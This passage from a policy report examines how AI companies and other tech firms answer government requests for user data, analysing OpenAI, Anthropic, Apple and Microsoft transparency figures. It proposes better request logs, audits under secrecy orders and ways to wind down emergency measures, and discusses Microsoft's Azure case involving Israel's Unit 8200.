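Hall and Hussain tested publicly available models, but a security agency may get a version with different safeguards. Some changes are reasonable, because disease specialists need to discuss dangerous viruses and police analysts have to read threats that a consumer app might decline to process. But each change could also weaken the model's refusal to screen people for their political opinions, and nobody outside the agency and the developer would notice.

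Hall acknowledges that his test can't show what someone with special access inside a government or an AI company could get a model to do. Chan, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should explain how they make their models follow their specifications and report how well the models do so. For a government version, the developer should rerun the whole test set after every change to its safeguards, using the agency's standing instructions and tools. If the results are too sensitive to publish, an inspector with the necessary clearance can run the test and publish the two error rates without the scenarios.

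## Reporting and auditing how the company answered

A model can pass every test while the company that runs it gives a ministry 100,000 names, because lawyers and reviewers make that decision rather than the model. Outsiders learn about such decisions mainly from transparency reports, in which companies state how many government requests they received and how they answered them.

### OpenAI's figures

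OpenAI received 37 government requests for user data in the first half of 2024. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 for the first half of 2026, about 21 times as many. In this table of four half-years, "answered" means that OpenAI disclosed at least some data. The 2026 page gives only the number of requests received.

| Half-year | Non-content | Content | Emergency | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
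| January–June 2024 | 29, answered 18 | 8, answered 6 | 0 | 37 |
| July–December 2024 | 57, answered 43 | 13, answered 10 | 1, answered 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224, answered 146 | 75, answered 62 | 10, answered 1 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

Requests probably grew because ChatGPT has more users and more police officers know that chats can be evidence. Even so, 794 requests in six months is fewer than one for every million weekly ChatGPT users. Emergency requests made up 3.5% of the total in early 2026, up from none two years earlier.

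In the second half of 2025, OpenAI answered 83% of content requests but only 65% of non-content requests, even though conversations are more private than account details. The likely reason is that content requires a warrant, so a judge has already checked the request, while an investigator can subpoena account details with a guess at an email address. A high rate for content therefore isn't a sign of weak protection.

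One request can also cover many people. The 146 non-content requests that OpenAI answered in that half-year concerned 307 accounts. In the same period, Apple received 1,260 device requests from mainland China, which listed 422,030 devices. Apple counts the devices officials ask about, but OpenAI counts accounts only after it has disclosed data about them. If OpenAI refused a ministry's demand for 100,000 names, readers of its report could not tell that demand from a refused request about one person.

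Anthropic received no government requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it answered both content requests it received and 7 of 20 non-content requests. It also received 7 requests to preserve data and no emergency requests. These were still its latest figures when it updated its transparency page in July 2026.

### Reading one disclosure in ten

OpenAI's record of one disclosure in ten emergency requests might suggest that it resists them firmly. The figure describes exactly what happened in those six months, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat the next request. Suppose that OpenAI has the same probability, p, of answering each one. The chance that it answers none or one of ten is:

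(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹

This chance falls to 2.5% when p is about 45%, so a higher rate would be hard to reconcile with the record. For the lower limit, the chance that OpenAI answers at least one of ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 2.5% when p is about 0.25%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is therefore about 0.25% to 45%.

Apple received 3,343 emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 2,652, or 79%. With so many requests, the same calculation gives a range of only 78% to 81%. If OpenAI were as likely as Apple to answer an emergency request, the chance of it answering so few would be less than 1 in 100,000. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the two companies may receive different kinds of requests. Apple says officials in an emergency generally want details of a customer's connections to its services, for example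 when someone is missing. An officer who contacts OpenAI may want conversations, or may have only a screenshot and no username.

Apple also reports that it rejected or challenged 258 requests and provided no data for another 433, for example because it had none that matched. If we leave out those 433, Apple disclosed data 91% of the time. It rejected or challenged about 2% of emergency requests from Britain, 10% of those from the United States and 13 of the 17 from India.

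OpenAI doesn't report refusals separately from failed searches. Its nine unanswered requests could have come from impostors, been about accounts that no longer existed, or involved people in real danger whom OpenAI failed to help. CyberInsider (2026) reports that Proton VPN, a service that hides users' internet addresses, denied all 47 requests it received in the first half of 2026 because it had no data that could identify the users. Those denials reflect how Proton designed its service, so we can't tell from them how its lawyers would treat a request for data Proton did have.

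A low disclosure rate can also mean that a company wrongly refused many requests. Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic do not report outcomes for the people in danger, so outsiders cannot compare lives saved by disclosure with lives lost through refusal. A company could ask the police what happened to those people a month after each request and publish the totals.

### Demands that the reports miss

If OpenAI received the health ministry's letter from the hypothetical epidemic, its user-data report would have no category for most of what the letter contains. The report has no column for whether a government had declared an emergency, so a surge in orders under an emergency decree would look like ordinary growth in content and non-content requests.

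The ministry's demand to flag future fevers doesn't fit OpenAI's three categories either, which cover only existing data. Reverse prompt searches have no category of their own. Apple counts American geofence requests separately, even though it says it has no data to provide. An AI company could count prompt searches and monitoring demands separately too, and should publish the numbers even when they are zero. Apple already states that it has never received an order for bulk data under American national security law.

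Companies that publish figures on content demands report them separately from their figures on user data, and the units vary by company. In the second half of 2024, Microsoft received 1,819 government requests to remove content and acted on 89% of them. It acted on 673 of China's 709 requests but only 96 of Russia's 247. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) instead counts restricted items, which fell from more than 84.6 million to 35 million in half a year, mainly because automated blocking in Indonesia declined. Neither unit suits an AI assistant, because one order not to discuss a drug could change a million future answers. An AI company should report the topic, the instruction it added and roughly how many conversations were affected. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* covers content moderation under the EU's Digital Services Act, so it would not reveal an order from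 a government outside the EU.

Requests to operators are harder to find. Anthropic encourages agencies to ask a business customer directly for that customer's data. Microsoft does too, according to its *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*. Microsoft received 190 requests about large customers in the second half of 2025. In 96 of them, the official withdrew the request, or Microsoft rejected it, had no data or sent the official to the customer. If the customer then handed over the data, Microsoft would still count the case as one in which it disclosed nothing. A health app with 5 million users may publish no report, so the ministry could get its list without changing any published count.

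American law limits what companies can publish about national security requests. These requests include orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and national security letters, which the FBI can use to demand basic account details without a judge's approval. Companies can report the number of requests as a range, and a company can use a narrower range if it waits longer to publish. OpenAI reports 0 to 249 requests for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reports 0 to 99 for 2024.

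A range that starts at zero may mean no requests or a few hundred, so the number of affected accounts can be more informative. Microsoft reports fewer than 500 surveillance orders for content in the first half of 2025, but they affected at least 33,500 accounts. OpenAI's national security requests affected at most 249 accounts. That is mildly reassuring, although it isn't clear whether OpenAI would count every account it searched or only those it identified.

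Reporting delays matter in an emergency. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta postponed its figures on user-data requests for the second half of 2025 to the next half-year. If a government had declared an emergency in July 2025 and asked Meta for data, the public might have waited a year or more to see any effect on the totals. Abdalla reports that the Global Network Initiative is preparing a study of how governments use legal process to get data from AI services. The study may fill some of these gaps.

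### A better record

Most of the missing information would be easy to publish if a reviewer wrote it down when the request arrived. The health app's operator could record the detective's request and the ministry's demand for names like this:

| Entry | Detective's request | Ministry's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting body | Local police, confirmed through the switchboard | Health ministry |
| Legal basis | Voluntary disclosure to prevent a death | Declaration of emergency; no specific power cited |
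| Time taken | 30 minutes | 40 hours |
| Scope asked | Everything on one account | Names of about 100,000 users |
| Scope granted | Recent login records and messages about the plan | Nothing; daily totals offered |
| User notice | Due when police confirm that it is safe | Public notice that the demand was made and refused |
| Expiry date | Preserved records expire after 90 days | Preserved records expire when the dispute ends |
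| Proof of deletion | Due at expiry | Due at expiry |

The two lines on scope are probably the most useful. OpenAI counts a request as answered whether it sent one telephone number or two years of conversations, so a reviewer who narrows every request gets no credit for it. AT&T's *Transparency Report* comes closer to showing scope because it includes demands the company partly or completely rejected.

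Some companies also publish their response times. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, reports the median hours it takes to send EU authorities a first response and a substantive one. It says the substantive response takes much longer because staff often have to ask the government follow-up questions. For emergencies, a company should also publish its slowest cases, because even with a median under 40 minutes, a few requests could have waited two days while someone was in danger.

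Deletion is the hardest entry to prove, because nobody can show that no other copy exists. A company can make its own copy easier to destroy by encrypting each set of preserved records with a separate key. When the records expire, two employees destroy the key and sign the log, and any forgotten backup becomes unreadable. Destroying the key doesn't affect the copy that the police or ministry received. The company can ask the agency to confirm in writing that it deleted that copy, and should record whether an independent regulator checked.

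The log would be valuable to a thief because it would show whom the police are investigating, so it should contain case numbers, with the names stored separately. The published version needs only totals by country and type of demand. Even small totals can be published, as Apple already lists countries that sent a single emergency request, such as Kuwait and Libya. The work is manageable, since even OpenAI received only about 30 requests a week in early 2026.

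### What auditors can check under secrecy orders

A company writes its own transparency report, so someone outside should check it. But a secrecy order, depending on its wording, may stop the company from showing the file to an auditor. Meta reports that 77.3% of the requests it received from American authorities in the first half of 2025 came with an order not to tell the user. An auditor who could not open any of those files would see less than a quarter of Meta's American cases from that period. Microsoft reports that 32% of its American legal demands in the second half of 2025 came with secrecy orders, or 1,823 orders.

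The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has run outside assessments of this kind for more than a decade. Under its *Assessment Toolkit*, independent assessors examine each member company every two to three years. According to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*, they review the company's policies and procedures and use case studies to examine what it did. GNI's board then decides whether the company is making a "good faith effort" to follow GNI's principles on privacy and free expression and is improving over time.

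In the Global Network Initiative's 2021–2022 assessments, assessors examined 11 companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. They held 114 interviews and studied 88 cases, according to *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). That averages eight cases per company. If a company mishandles one request in 100, eight random cases would include a mishandled one only about 8% of the time. Case studies are therefore better at showing how a procedure works than how often it fails. An AI company with 28 emergency requests in half a year could let an assessor read every one not covered by a secrecy order.

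Assessors have also struggled to get documents. Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledges that companies limited access by claiming attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* adds that the companies cited trade secrets, and criticises the lack of any substantial discussion of national security requests. Access Now, a digital-rights group, wanted assessors to have unfettered access to company data. An AI company can reduce the problem by keeping its lawyers' advice out of the log, because facts such as when a request arrived and what the company sent are much harder to call legal advice.

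Auditors can still learn a good deal without opening a sealed file or seeing any names. They can ask an engineer how many times staff exported user data for a government, and compare the total with the number of disclosures in the log. If the system recorded 95 exports and the log contains 90, someone has to explain the other five.

Auditors can also test the procedure by sending an urgent request from an invented agency about a dummy account, with the agreement of one senior manager. The reviewers should look up the agency, fail to find it and send no data. Ten such tests would show whether reviewers make the check at all, but not how often they skip it.

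Sealed entries need protection from later editing, because an embarrassed company might rewrite its reasons before a secrecy order ends. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document, can reveal such edits because changing even one letter produces a different code. The company could publish a hash of the whole log every night, after adding random text so that nobody can guess the contents. It would do this whether or not a request had arrived, so the hash would reveal nothing about any request. When the order ends, an auditor can recalculate the hash from the original log and see whether anyone altered it. This method can't detect an entry that was false when the reviewer wrote it.

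An auditor also needs a clear rule to check the record against. One of Microsoft's principles is that it discloses customer data only when the law compels it to. But Microsoft also says that it sometimes gives officials data in life-threatening emergencies, which American law permits but does not require. Read strictly, the principle forbids these disclosures, even ones that save lives, so Microsoft should add the exception to it.

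### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

A government that buys cloud storage or an AI model supplies its own data, and the seller may know very little about that data. In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

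In May, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the August report, it hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry.

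Microsoft had promised its customers not to read their content, so the investigators worked from the company's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages. These showed that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services, but storage bills don't show what kind of data a customer keeps. The journalists had sources who knew what the recordings were, and Microsoft acknowledged that the journalists had information it could not get itself. By the time Microsoft acted, the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere.

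Neither transparency reports nor outside assessments would have revealed this. Microsoft reports that it disclosed no Azure content belonging to commercial, public-sector or educational customers in the same half-year. That can be true regardless of the phone calls, because the military unit was the customer and already had the recordings. Microsoft had also been through the Global Network Initiative's 2021–2022 assessment, but those assessments focus on how companies respond to government demands and restrictions. Access Now has since taken a particular interest in Microsoft's assessment of how customers used its products for mass surveillance in the West Bank or Gaza. Microsoft has promised to share a summary of a wider outside review of its effects on human rights.

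An AI developer is in much the same position when a ministry uses its model. It can see how much text the ministry sends, when, and to which model. If a ministry bought the model to draft leaflets and then sends a million documents through it every night, the developer has a reason to ask why. The contract could give the developer the right to ask and require the ministry to report any major change of purpose. But a ministry could give a false answer, and the volume might look normal for an agency that processes benefit claims.

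The developer could learn more by reading the documents, but hospitals and defence ministries have good reasons to refuse. If a supplier can read every customer's files, another government can demand them from it. An inspector inside the customer's own government, with access to the system and no duty to the agency that runs it, is usually a better choice. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* describes an initiative, announced in August 2026, to give such inspectors tools, training and expertise. Many inspectors will need this help, but they should also get advice from people who don't sell the models, since OpenAI has an interest in what they conclude about its customers.

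### When the emergency ends

Emergency measures often outlast their purpose because nobody has the job of ending them. In the invented epidemic, the operator should give one person that job on the day it accepts an order. It should set its software to stop the reports and remove the added instructions on the order's expiry date. If the government renews the order, the same person should check the new text before switching anything back on. A review every 90 days is also sensible, because some governments renew emergencies for decades.

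The operator should tell people before it deletes their records, because someone whom the ministry wrongly confined may need a copy to complain or claim compensation. It could give everyone affected 60 days to ask for a copy, then delete the rest unless a court has ordered it to keep them. It should keep the decision log for longer, since a public inquiry may take a year or more and the log contains no conversations.

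The end of an emergency is less obvious when the request is about one person. Google says it will notify a user after an emergency "if we learn that the emergency has passed". The police may never think to call the company, so the reviewer should call them on a set date and ask whether the emergency is over.

The operator should also find out whether the measure worked. Suppose a court upheld the ministry's order and the operator reported 54,450 people, having predicted that 4,500 of them would be infected. If tests confirmed only 2,000, the flags were right less than half as often as expected, and the ministry should know that before it asks for the same system again. The review should examine refusals just as closely. If the operator turned down a hospital's request and a patient died, the reviewers need to know which check caused the delay and whether a telephone call could have replaced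 it.

The operator should also delete the classifier, because another official could ask for a version that finds something else. The operator can keep the error rates and a description of the method, which would help in another epidemic.

Finally, the operator should ask the ministry to delete the names and to have the privacy regulator confirm the deletion. Health staff may have copied some of the names into other files, as Australian officials did with contact-tracing data. If nobody confirms the deletion, the operator should list it as unconfirmed in its next transparency report.
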